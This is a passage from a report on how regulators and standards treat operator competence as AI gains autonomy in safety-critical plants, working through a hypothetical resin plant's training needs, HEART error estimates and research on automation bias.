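A successor to the technical report, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, with further parts for guidance and worked examples. It was still in draft in 2025, as was the third edition of IEC 61508. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, which the safety consultancy Adelard completed for the UK's nuclear regulator in March 2026, includes the technical report, but not TS 22440, in its overview of current international standards. An organisation should check the status of both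 drafts before citing them in a contract. The safety arguments for most existing plants will in any case rest on the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

### EASA's provisions on training and licences

EASA is more explicit than the AI Act about training, though its provisions on AI are not yet binding. Its 2024 concept paper contains several that bear on operators. An applicant, meaning a company that seeks approval for an AI system, should:

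- state what expertise it expects of each user, including its assumptions about their training (objective CO-01);
- identify the new competencies that users need and deal with any gaps in training (ET-07);
- assess the risk that users will lose skills, and reduce it through a training needs analysis and the training that follows from it (ET-08).

A training needs analysis compares what a job demands with what people can do, to find what they must be taught. EASA does not explain how to do one for an AI system. ET-08 also specifies training as the remedy before the analysis begins. If operators are losing a skill because they never use it, giving them back some manual work may help more than a course.

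Under EASA's provisions for organisations, a company should also adapt its training processes and syllabus to AI (ORG-07), and the licences and certificates of the people who use the system should account for it (ORG-08). EASA also wants awareness training for everyone from top management down, and considers it equally important for instructors, examiners and inspectors. This is sensible because an examiner who doesn't understand how a model fails cannot judge whether a pilot would notice the failure.

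Many of the technical objectives in EASA's concept paper depend on the AI's level and on how critical its function is. EASA treats these separately, noting that even a level 1A system, which only improves information, could be critical to safety. The provisions on training processes and licences do not vary by level. However, EASA expects that at each step from level 1B to 2B, users will become more likely to accept a wrong output without evaluating it, which would be a reason to vary the training too.

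EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, the notice covers levels 1 and 2, lists training organisations among those affected, and was to be followed by a second notice in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA still described both the notice and the separate draft on level 3 as proposals. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, which is a good question for any plant. For advanced automation, it suggested they also ask who remains responsible for a decision, so at least that question was still open.

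### The UK nuclear regulator

Site licences already require nuclear operators in Britain to provide suitable training and use suitably qualified people. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has been working out how these requirements should apply to AI.

Adelard's report for ONR draws on existing literature to list the competences operators need. They include general digital skills, the ability to recognise ethical problems, and an understanding of computing, of AI and its data, and of language where people instruct the system in words. The most demanding is knowledge of the application. To take responsibility for an AI's output, operators need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. This is much closer than AI literacy to what the resin plant will need when the model is wrong. But it is hard to achieve when the AI does something no person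 could do, and Adelard acknowledges that failures are then harder to detect. The report also recommends further research to define the competences.

Adelard notes that as a system becomes more autonomous, people find it harder to detect and control its failures, and that their oversight of highly autonomous systems may shrink to reviewing logs and trends. An organisation should therefore analyse the risks and benefits to decide whether to reduce the autonomy until operators have adequate control. It may also start a new system in a mode where the system acts only on request, and give it more autonomy later. The resin plant could therefore respond to a gap in competence by training its operators further or by leaving them in control of the feed valve for another year.

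ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI to analyse images, before any formal decision on them. The report says it would be beneficial for operators to understand the system's purpose, basic workings, failure modes and limits. The companies' safety cases, the documented arguments that a plant is safe enough, will also need to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff skills and awareness in the short and long term. ONR considers this particularly important where a person makes the final decision on the AI's recommendation, and where losing the AI could affect safety. A purely advisory system can meet both conditions, so on this view skill decay needs attention even when a system has little autonomy.

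ONR also expects the organisation as a whole to be competent. A company that buys AI from a contractor must be an "intelligent customer", which means having, or having access to, enough knowledge to judge the product and understand how it fails. The more safety relies on the AI, the stronger these skills should be. They are scarce in the nuclear sector, but a company cannot leave everything to the supplier, because it stays legally accountable. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR does not regulate resin plants. But the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, contributed to it, so similar expectations may spread beyond the nuclear sector.

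None of these documents explains how to work out what a particular group of operators lacks, how much training would fix it, or what result would show that the training had worked. More exact rules exist elsewhere, such as Germany's qualification requirements for people who supervise driverless vehicles and the rules requiring pilots to keep up recent practice.

| Rule or guidance | Who must be competent | At what | Who judges it | Does it change with autonomy? |
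|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI for the company | AI literacy, with no set level | The company | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody directly; the design must make oversight possible | Understanding, overriding and stopping the system | The provider, and an outside assessor where the law requires one | Yes, oversight measures must suit the level |
| AI Act, Article 26 | People assigned to oversight | Oversight, with no content specified | The organisation, subject to checks by authorities | Only through the measures the provider sets under Article 14 |
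| IEC 61508 (2010) | Everyone responsible for a stage of the safety system's life | Their specific duties | The organisation, with documented evidence | Not directly; it changes with consequences, integrity level and novelty |
| IEC 61511 | Operators in process plants | What the safety system does and how to respond | The organisation | No |
| EASA concept paper (2024, not binding) | Users, managers, instructors, examiners and inspectors | AI as it affects their post | The organisation, and licensing authorities | Many technical objectives do; the provisions on training processes and licences do not |
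| Adelard (advice to ONR) | Operators and the adopting organisation | AI, data and the task itself | Not settled | Yes, and the answer may be less autonomy |
| ONR (not a formal position) | Operators, and the organisation as a customer | The AI's purpose, limits and failures | The organisation in its safety case, which regulators assess | Not directly; it changes with how far safety relies on the AI |

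## How to find what operators will lack at a higher level of autonomy

The nuclear industry already has a procedure for working out what its staff need to learn, called the systematic approach to training. It requires every course to be based on an analysis of the job. A 2021 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the approach into five phases: analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation.

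The first phase begins with a training needs analysis, which determines whether people need training and, if so, what kind. A job analysis then produces a checked list of the tasks in the job, and a task analysis identifies the knowledge, skills and attitudes that each task requires. The UK armed forces use a similar procedure. Their *JSP 822 Vol 10 Glossary* (2023) allows for an analysis of a change that is only "perceived", which is sensible because the result may be that nobody needs training.

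The procedure works best for a job that people already do, since experienced staff can describe it. An organisation that raises a system's autonomy has to analyse a job that nobody there has done yet. In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, Osborne and Nicholson describe how their programme at the University of York asked demonstration projects on autonomous systems to report every quarter what knowledge, skills and behaviours the work required. Most could not, even with prompting and support. Osborne and Nicholson concluded that training needs analysis needs new methods, but did not propose one.

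An organisation can adapt the nuclear procedure to a change in autonomy in six steps:

1. List the operators' tasks before and after the change, including failures and restarts.
2. Mark each task as removed, new, or kept but rarer.
3. Calculate how much practice each operator will get.
4. Rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency.
5. Compare what the tasks demand with what operators can do now.
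6. Choose a remedy for each gap: redesign, a better procedure, training, expert support, or refusing the higher level of autonomy.

### An invented plant with three modes

The resin plant is the example here, with invented figures. It has 20 operators and a reactive liquid that turns into flammable gas if it escapes from a pipe, so a second AI looks for gas leaks using cameras, microphones and gas sensors. This AI flags 240 suspected leaks a year, but many are false alarms, caused for example by a puff of steam. The plant can run this AI in three modes.

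- In advice mode, the AI flags a suspected leak. An operator judges whether it is real and, if so, isolates that section of pipe by closing the valves on either side.
- In veto mode, the AI announces that it will isolate the section or dismiss the alarm, and does so unless an operator vetoes the decision within 60 seconds.
- In automatic mode, the AI isolates or dismisses by itself. It refers only the 10 cases a year that it cannot settle.

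A separate conventional trip, which uses no AI, remains in place throughout. It shuts the main valves when fixed gas detectors measure a set concentration of gas. The trip limits the harm from a bad decision, but it acts later than a good operator would and may miss a small leak far from any detector.

### Listing and marking the tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) suggest starting the list from safety barriers, which their employer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, uses to manage major accidents. Some barriers are technical, such as a valve that closes automatically. Others are tasks that operators must do to prevent, detect or control an accident. The resin plant can therefore take each way a leak could turn into a fire and write down every point at which somebody has to do something. This is a better starting point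 than a job description, which mostly covers normal days.

Osborne and Nicholson observe that new technology removes parts of a role, adds others and changes the rest, so people have to unlearn as well as learn. A task can become harder even if operators do it just as often, and the plant should mark that too. The plant's list for a move from advice mode to automatic mode might look like this.

| Task | In advice mode | In automatic mode | Mark |
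|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge each flag | 12 a year per operator | No longer necessary | Removed |
| Judge whether a suspected leak is real | 12 a year per operator | One every two years, always a hard one | Kept but rarer |
| Close the valves by hand | After every leak the operator judges real | In referred cases, or when the AI fails | Kept but rarer |
| Notice a leak that the AI missed | Possible on any shift | Possible on any shift, with less reason to look | Kept but harder |
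| Finish an isolation that stopped halfway | Does not arise, as the operator works the valves | When a valve sticks or a signal fails | New |
| Take a faulty AI out of service | Can wait, as the operator can ignore bad advice | Urgent, because the AI acts on its mistakes | New |
| Restart after an isolation | The operator knows why the valves closed | The operator first has to find out why | Kept but harder |

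Four of the seven tasks are new or harder, and a list that covered only normal operation would probably include none of them. The restart is the easiest to overlook because it happens as often as before, so a count of events would show no change. But the operator who restarts the section is no longer the one who decided to shut it.

### Counting practice per person

In advice mode, 20 operators share 240 suspected leaks a year, so each judges 12. In veto mode each operator still sees 12, but the AI has already made the decision, so the operator rarely works through a case from the first reading to the closed valve. The plant should count the cases that operators work through, because a count of alarms on the screen would not show this loss of practice. In automatic mode, the operators share 10 referred cases a year, so each gets one every two years.

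That figure is an average, and chance will spread the cases unevenly. If each referral is equally likely to reach any of the 20 operators, about 12 will get none in a given year, and about 7 will still have had none after two years. The plant cannot control which shift a leak happens on, so it should plan for an operator who has had no practice.

The hard cases may be no rarer than they were. If the AI refers the same 10 cases that operators used to find hardest, each operator will meet one every two years, just as in advice mode. But operators will lose the other 11 or so cases a year, the easier ones that taught them how steam looks on the camera and how a real leak sounds. A manager who expects operators to cope with rare, hard leaks because they always have is overlooking that they learned to do so by handling the easier ones.

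### Rating the tasks

The IAEA's guide gives an example of rating tasks on three scales from 1 to 5. Difficulty ranges from tasks anyone could do untrained to tasks that take extensive training and practice. Importance is rated by the effect of doing the task badly, from no effect on safe operation to certain injury, damage or loss of safe operation. Frequency ranges from less than once a year (1), through about once a month (3), to about once a day (5).

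In advice mode, the plant might score the task of judging a suspected leak as 3 for difficulty, 4 for importance and 3 for frequency. The importance is 4 because a mistake "might cause injury"; without the conventional trip, it would probably be 5. In automatic mode, the difficulty rises to 4 because operators are left with only the hard cases, and the frequency drops to 1. Any task that comes up less than once a year scores 1, so an event every two years gets the same score as one every twenty. The plant should therefore record the actual interval next to the score.

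A low frequency score can also lead to the wrong decision. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs nuclear sites, has its own version of the systematic approach. Under DOE's *Training Program Handbook* (1994), staff use the ratings to sort tasks into three groups. "No train" tasks need no formal training because people can learn them on the job, "train" tasks need formal training, and "overtrain" tasks need formal training plus periodic practice. The tasks range from difficult, important and frequent to easy, unimportant and rare, with frequency given less weight than difficulty and importance. Even so, a plant that applied this ordering carelessly would conclude that operators need less training in judging leaks as the AI takes over more of the judging.

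DOE deals with rare tasks better in a companion handbook on job analysis (DOE, 1994), which treats low frequency as a mark of an "overtrain" task, along with extreme consequences and a need for frequent practice. One mark of an ordinary "train" task is that people stay proficient at it by doing related tasks. In advice mode, handling easy leaks keeps operators good at hard ones, so ordinary training may be enough. In automatic mode, operators no longer handle the easy leaks, so the hard ones become "overtrain" tasks.

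The companion handbook also has a "pre-train" group, for very rare tasks that come with enough notice for people to train just beforehand. Restarting the plant after a long shutdown belongs in this group, but responding to a suspected leak does not, because it comes without notice.

DOE collects its ratings by sending a questionnaire to the people who do the job and their supervisors. For the new tasks they can only guess, because nobody at the resin plant has had to finish an isolation that the AI left half done. The plant could ask a few operators to walk through the task before they rate it, or ask a company that already runs the system in automatic mode. The supplier should also have useful data, and the IAEA advises owners of new nuclear facilities to require such data in the contract.

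### Comparing the demands with present ability

To find a gap, the plant needs a standard for each task and a measurement of how well operators meet it. The standard for closing valves is simple. Operators must close the right valves in the right order within a set number of minutes. The IAEA warns that standards are hardest to set for tasks that consist mostly of thinking, and judging a leak is one of those. The plant can partly solve this problem by having operators judge recordings of past alarms whose cause it later established. Operators do this without seeing what the AI concluded, and the plant counts how many they get right.

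Ringstad and colleagues distinguish the performance of the model alone, the person alone, and the two together. The plant needs to measure how the person performs alone, because good results with the AI can hide a loss of skill.

Today's score is also only a starting point, because operators will have to do the task after a long time without practice. The plant can't measure the effect of that gap in advance, but it could estimate it roughly by testing operators who have just returned from several months' leave. But many operators can expect a longer gap in automatic mode.

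Individual scores also don't show how well operators work together. Osborne and Nicholson note that a team's competence is more than the sum of its members' competences for this reason. At the resin plant, one operator reads the sensors while another walks to the valve. Even if both are capable, they can isolate the wrong section if they use different names for the same one. The plant should therefore test some tasks with a whole shift team.

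### Ranking the gaps with HEART

The comparison will probably turn up more gaps than the plant can close at once. Human reliability analysis can help rank them. It estimates how likely people are to fail at a task and which conditions make failure more likely. One of the quicker methods is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) describes the method and reviews the evidence for it.

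The analyst first matches the task to one of nine general types, each with a basic probability of error. The analyst then picks the conditions that apply from a list of 38. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 11 for a shortage of time. Since conditions are rarely at their worst, the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies and calculates a factor:

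factor = (maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1

The basic probability times all the factors gives the estimate.

Suppose an operator in automatic mode has to isolate a section of pipe in a referred case. The nearest general task type is moving a system into a new state by following a procedure with some checking, and its basic error probability is 0.003. The analyst judges that unfamiliarity applies at 40 percent of its maximum, which gives a factor of 16 × 0.4 + 1 = 7.4. Time pressure at 20 percent of its maximum gives 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3. The estimated error probability is 0.003 × 7.4 × 3 = 0.067, or about one failure in 15 attempts. If training reduced unfamiliarity to 10 percent of its maximum, its factor would fall to 2.6 and the estimate to 0.023, or about one failure in 43 attempts.

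The same arithmetic works for comparing gaps. For example, each operator might restart a section about twice a year, with no deadline. If unfamiliarity applies at 10 percent and time pressure doesn't apply, the estimate is 0.003 × 2.6, or about 0.008. If the two failures would do similar harm, the referred leak should come first.

Analysts can also use HEART to compare remedies. Without any training, a redesign that removed the time pressure would bring the estimate for the referred leak down to 0.003 × 7.4 = 0.022, slightly lower than training achieves. This ranking doesn't depend on the 0.003, because both estimates are multiplied by it. It does depend on the analyst's percentages, including the drop from 40 to 10 percent, which is an assumption about how well the training works. The lower estimate with training follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that the training will succeed.

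The choice of task type matters even more. One of HEART's types is a complex task that requires a high level of comprehension and skill, with a basic probability of 0.16. If the analyst chose this type for a referred leak instead, the same factors would push the result above 1, which means that the operator is practically certain to fail. Another type, responding correctly to a system command with help from an automated supervisory system, seems to fit supervising AI. Its basic probability is 0.00002, which would give an estimate of about 0.0004. But this type assumes that the automated system interprets the situation accurately, which is in doubt when an AI refers a case or gets one wrong. Two honest analysts could thus produce results more than a thousandfold apart for the same task.

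Some evidence supports HEART. In a 1997 test by Kirwan and colleagues, ten assessors used it to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew, and the estimates correlated significantly with the real rates. For their update, Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers that met their criteria. They left 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, some because new evidence supported the old multiplier and others because they found no evidence against it.

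There is least evidence about the conditions operators face when supervising automation. The list has no entry for automation bias, and its multiplier for boredom is only about 1.4. Bell and Williams want more research on tasks with little intrinsic meaning, which they think are becoming more common as technology leaves people less to do. How to include AI in such calculations at all is an open problem, according to *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024).

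The resin plant can use HEART to put gaps in a rough order and to see which condition contributes most to each. Bell and Williams think the relative effects of the conditions are more certain than their absolute sizes, so the plant should not put 0.023 in its safety case as the probability that a trained operator will fail.

### Choosing a remedy

The IAEA cautions that training alone is often not the best way to correct poor performance, and recommends a thorough search for the root cause first. Its guide suggests asking whether earlier staff managed the task, whether the task has changed, whether procedures or equipment get in the way, and whether the organisation rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose operators at the resin plant hesitate to isolate a section because a manager complained about the last false alarm. They already know how to do it, so a course would not address their hesitation.

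Before a new task exists, the plant can ask whether its best operator, rested and in practice, could do it with the information and time available, even though there is no poor performance to investigate yet.

If not, training the others cannot help, and the plant has to change the design or not adopt the higher level. In automatic mode, for instance, the AI could isolate a section whenever its confidence is low, and operators could investigate afterwards. That would cause at most ten extra shutdowns a year. It would be worthwhile if isolation is safe at every stage of a batch, which the functional safety specialist would have to confirm.

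If the best operator could do a task but would need information that is hard to find, the plant needs a clearer display or procedure. For example, an operator who restarts a section after an automatic isolation needs to know what the AI detected, and the system can show that on one screen. If the best operator could do the task but most of the others couldn't, they lack skill, and training is the natural choice. If even the best operator would need to know how the model works, the plant needs expert support, provided the task can wait for it. The 60 seconds of veto mode are too short to phone a specialist, explain the problem and get an answer.

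Remedies also differ in how much upkeep they need. Shift crews at nuclear power plants typically get 80 hours of continuing training a year, according to the IAEA, which adds that the analysis should determine the actual amount. At that rate, the resin plant would need 1,600 hours a year for its 20 operators. It may be cheaper to have the AI refer some routine cases to them too. If it referred 50 randomly chosen routine cases a year along with the 10 hard ones, each operator would handle three cases a year instead of one every two years. The system would be slightly less autonomous, but its operators would get regular practice on real equipment.

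The plant must be prepared to refuse the higher level. Ringstad and colleagues criticise current approaches to AI risk for assuming that human oversight is feasible and so relying too much on people as the last barrier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an argument much like Bainbridge's to AI agents. It recommends that designers treat the human overseer's needs as a constraint from the start, which suits a chemical plant too. If the plant has considered the other remedies on paper and operators would still be likely to fail at a critical task, it should stay in advice mode.

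### Does the need rise steadily with autonomy?

The IET advises organisations to consider more training or expert support "as the level of autonomy increases". The resin plant gives reason to doubt that every increase adds to the need, though the advice could be read that way. The table covers the plant's three modes and the redesign in which the AI isolates a section whenever it is unsure.

| Mode | Cases each operator works through | When the AI cannot decide | Need for quick judgement beyond what practice provides | Need to investigate and restart |
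|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 12 a year | The operator was going to decide anyway | Low | Low |
| Veto | Few | The operator has 60 seconds to step in | High | Moderate |
| Automatic | One every two years | The operator has to decide, out of practice | High | High |
| Isolate when unsure | None against the clock | The AI closes the valves | Low | Highest |

The need for quick judgement peaks at middle levels of autonomy, where the AI has taken away operators' practice but they are still the fallback. It falls when the system can reach a safe state alone, but it does not disappear, because an AI that misses a leak altogether registers no uncertainty and will not isolate anything. The conventional trip covers part of that risk, and operators have to cover the rest. Meanwhile, the need to work out what happened and whether it is safe to restart keeps rising, so the plant would have to change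 its training rather than cut it.

This argument rests on one invented plant, and experiments have not settled the matter. Wickens and colleagues disagree with Jamieson and Skraaning about whether people handle failures worse as automation increases, but both sides studied people who still had to step in. Their results therefore apply to the first three rows of the table but barely to the fourth.

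Even in the first three modes, the answer depends on whether the plant measures errors per case or errors per year. Suppose operators in advice mode are fully familiar with the task and under the same time pressure as before. HEART then gives an error probability of 0.003 × 3 = 0.009 per case, or about two mishandled cases a year out of 240. In automatic mode the probability per case is more than seven times higher, at 0.067, but operators would handle only 10 cases a year and so mishandle fewer, about two every three years. To know whether the plant has become safer, its managers would also have to count the AI's mistakes in the other 230 cases. But the safety of a worker standing next to a referred leak depends on how well the operator handles that one case, so the plant still has to close the gap.

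### Signs of a poor analysis

A safety manager can often tell from the finished document that something went wrong. Several signs are worth looking for.

- Every gap has led to a course. In a real plant, at least a few gaps should come from a bad display, an unclear procedure or a lack of time.
- In every failure on the list, the AI stops working or sounds an alarm. The analysts have then left out the cases in which it keeps running and is wrong, which are the hardest for operators to detect.
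- Operators and supervisors appear to agree on every rating. DOE expects the two groups to differ because they see the job differently, and wants analysts to look into large differences. A table of neat averages may mean that nobody did.
- An error probability appears without a range, or without the percentages and the task type that produced it.
- The document records decisions without reasons. DOE requires a record of the reasoning and recommends keeping it for as long as the training programme lasts. Without one, nobody can tell which conclusions still hold after the supplier updates the model.
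- The plant signed the contract for automatic mode before the analysis began. By then it is expensive to redesign the system and embarrassing to refuse it, so the analysts will tend to find that training is enough.

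## What to teach operators, and how

Once the resin plant knows which gaps training should close, it has to decide what to teach and how. EASA lists topics for everyone who designs, builds or operates aviation systems with AI:

- basic concepts of AI;
- the capabilities and levels of AI-based systems;
- human factors, including how people interact with AI and how it explains its output;
- the interface between one AI and another;
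- ethics-based assessment;
- safety management;
- information security management;
- any other aspect of AI that matters to the person's own post.

The list suits an awareness course for a whole company, but operators need the last item far more than the other seven. An operator could master those seven and still not know that the resin plant's AI mistakes steam for gas on cold mornings. The plant can work out what to teach under the last item from the tasks it has already listed.

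### What each task requires

In advice mode, operators judge whether a suspected leak is real, so they need to know where this AI tends to be wrong. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave domain experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. These were small workshops about people's experience, so they don't show how many more errors the second approach would catch. But the resin plant can easily prepare operators to use it, with recordings of steam the AI mistook for gas, a leak it missed because the wind blew the gas away from the sensors, and a leak it placed in the wrong section.

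Operators also need to know what the confidence display means. Suppose that last year the AI showed 90 percent confidence for 50 suspected leaks, and 30 of them were real. Operators should then learn that "90 percent" at this plant means about 60 percent. The supplier's test data cannot provide this figure, because the plant may have more steam or fewer leaks than the test site. General knowledge of AI gives operators a reason to check the displayed confidence, because a model can show high confidence and still be wrong.

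Operators have only 60 seconds in veto mode, so they have to learn beforehand which one or two readings would best reveal a mistake, and which way to err. A needless isolation loses production, but if the AI dismisses a real leak, gas keeps escaping until somebody notices or the conventional trip acts. Operators should therefore check dismissals more carefully than isolations, and veto a dismissal whenever the readings leave real doubt. This rule applies only at stages of the batch when isolation is safe.

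An operator who takes over must know what the AI has already done, what it is still doing and how to stop it. If an isolation stops halfway, the operator has to find out which valves have moved before touching any. Almost all of this is knowledge of the plant, and a general course on AI adds very little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats taking over as less demanding than detecting the AI's errors. That is plausible when the operator knows a takeover is necessary and has kept track of events, but less plausible when an alarm sounds after three quiet hours.

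Before a restart, the operator must find out why the valves closed and whether the AI is fit to go back into service. Operators need to know where the system records what it detected, what somebody must inspect on site, and who can authorise the restart. They also need to know that, while a colleague will probably be careful after an embarrassing mistake, a deployed model will generally repeat its mistake until somebody changes the model, the sensors or the conditions.

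General knowledge helps most when the AI has left its operating domain, because the screen may not show this. A model usually produces an answer for any input, and its confidence can stay high on inputs unlike anything in its training data. EASA wants designers to include monitoring for such inputs, and the plant should ask its supplier for it. But software can only monitor what its sensors record, and an operator may be the only one who knows that contractors put up scaffolding in front of a camera this morning. Operators need a short list of the conditions in which the supplier tested the AI, examples of changes that would invalidate those tests, and instructions on which mode to switch to when they see such a change.

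### Human-AI resource management

Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, which means making good use of all the available people, equipment and procedures. It covers communication, situation awareness, problem solving, decision making and teamwork. EASA proposes an equivalent for people who work with AI, human-AI resource management, although it says that the notion still needs a definition. It gives examples of what can go wrong:

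- the person does not keep to the agreed division of tasks;
- teamwork breaks down, for instance because of a lack of trust;
- cross-checks are incomplete or incorrect;
- the person and the AI misunderstand each other;
- the AI's representation of the situation differs from the person's;
- it is unclear who has the authority to decide.

EASA presents this as an objective for designers, but a shift team can practise avoiding several of these errors. At the resin plant, the division of tasks deserves the most practice because it changes with the mode. An operator who mistakes the mode may wait for an isolation that will not happen. Teams can practise stating the mode aloud at every shift change and whenever somebody switches it.

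If the AI replaces one of two people who used to check each other's work, EASA expects the company to review its cross-checking procedures so that they remain at least as effective as they were with two people. Crew training is less useful as a guide to communicating with the AI, because the resin plant's AI can't notice doubt in someone's voice or reconsider when challenged, as a good co-pilot can. Practice in raising concerns therefore helps only among the people on shift.

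### Warnings and general courses on AI

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that telling operators about automation bias, the easiest way to address it, is ineffective. The review also found the bias in teams.

A 2025 trial with doctors supports the same conclusion and is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on average and the others 84.9 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.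 If the whole difference came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the bias, only that considerable bias remained after 20 hours of teaching. Such courses may still help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors gain more from AI support when they have been trained in AI literacy.

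Experience in the job itself gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. The simulated product was wrong so often that these figures are a poor guide to error rates in practice, but they are a reason to spend more of an operator's course on recognising leaks than on AI in general.

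### Letting the AI fail in training

A more promising method is to let the AI mislead operators in training, where its errors do no harm. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

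Of the participants who had received only the warning, 80 percent failed to catch that fault in time, compared with 18.2 percent of those who had experienced misses in training. The results came from only 23 people, but the difference was statistically significant. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well, with failure rates of 22.2 and 18.2 percent. The first group had apparently learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training. Such training would let the resin plant's operators experience their first miss in a simulation instead of in a building full of flammable gas.

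The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but diagnosed it wrongly, and 74 percent of participants followed the diagnosis. There was no real difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

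Practice with an aid's wrong diagnoses makes people less likely to follow wrong diagnoses later. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported this in 2008, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) confirmed it with 88 students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 4.5 percent of this group followed it, compared with 20.4 percent of the students who had not seen it fail.

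The students also kept checking the aid's diagnoses after their trust in it had recovered. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They went on looking up 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students with no early failure. However, Manzey and colleagues could follow this for only two hours, and results over longer intervals are less encouraging. In another experiment, 45 people took a test one week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were still very prone to accept its wrong diagnoses, and the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test. In a further experiment with 40 people, training on a reliable rather than an unreliable system made little difference to later performance or complacency.

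The resin plant should therefore train operators on every main kind of failure, and should not assume that one session will protect them for years.

Some people look at the right evidence and still miss what it shows. Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had opened every reading needed to disprove it, but four of those five could not correctly recall the readings. A checklist that only makes operators open the right screens would not have helped these students. The plant could instead have operators say what a gas reading is and what it implies before the AI's diagnosis appears. This would probably hold their attention better, although the experiment did not test it.

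Failure training can also teach operators to ignore the AI if it is wrong in half of the drills but far less often on a real shift. The plant should mix in many cases where the AI is right, tell operators its real error rate afterwards, and count how often they reject good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice.

### Manual work and rare events

Manual practice should concentrate on the tasks the AI now does. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 56 students either no aid or one of three aids. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried the actions out once the student had confirmed them. After the researchers took the aids away, students who had used either of the first two were better than before at stabilising the system by hand, much like those who had worked without an aid. Students who had used the third had not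 improved in the same way, though they diagnosed faults about as well as the others.

Airline pilots, in apparent contrast, keep their manual control better than the thinking behind it. This is probably because the students had to keep checking the aid's diagnoses and so practised diagnosis throughout, while pilots can leave much of the thinking to the automation. At the resin plant, the AI takes over both judgement and valve control in automatic mode, so operators will need practice in both.

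Operators can do some of this practice on shift. In veto mode, for example, the system could hide the AI's decision for the first 30 seconds while the operator records a judgement, and still act at the end of the minute if nobody has intervened. This takes almost no extra effort and produces a running record of how well operators judge leaks unaided.

Operators need simulation to practise for rare events, but no set of drills can cover them all. *Training for Generalization* (Billman, Catrambone and colleagues, 2018) studied how to prepare people for problems outside their training. The researchers taught 27 aerospace engineering students, in two groups, to run simulated space station equipment. Both groups learned the same procedures and the same principles of how the equipment worked. One group learned them together and answered questions that required prediction, while the other learned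 them separately and answered questions that required only recall. Both groups then had to write a procedure for testing a valve, which nobody had taught them to do. The median score was 15 points in the first group and 5 in the second. However, the first group did significantly better on only one of the tasks that involved running procedures. The study was exploratory and tested the students directly after training.

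Still, the method is easy to adopt. The resin plant can teach operators the order in which to close the valves together with what each valve does to the pressure in the pipe, and ask them what would happen if the second valve stuck. It can start without a replica of its control room, as Bahner and colleagues ran their simulation on an ordinary PC.

### Explanations from the AI

A supplier may offer explanations of the AI's output to help operators spot mistakes, but the evidence from medicine is discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations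 contained errors.

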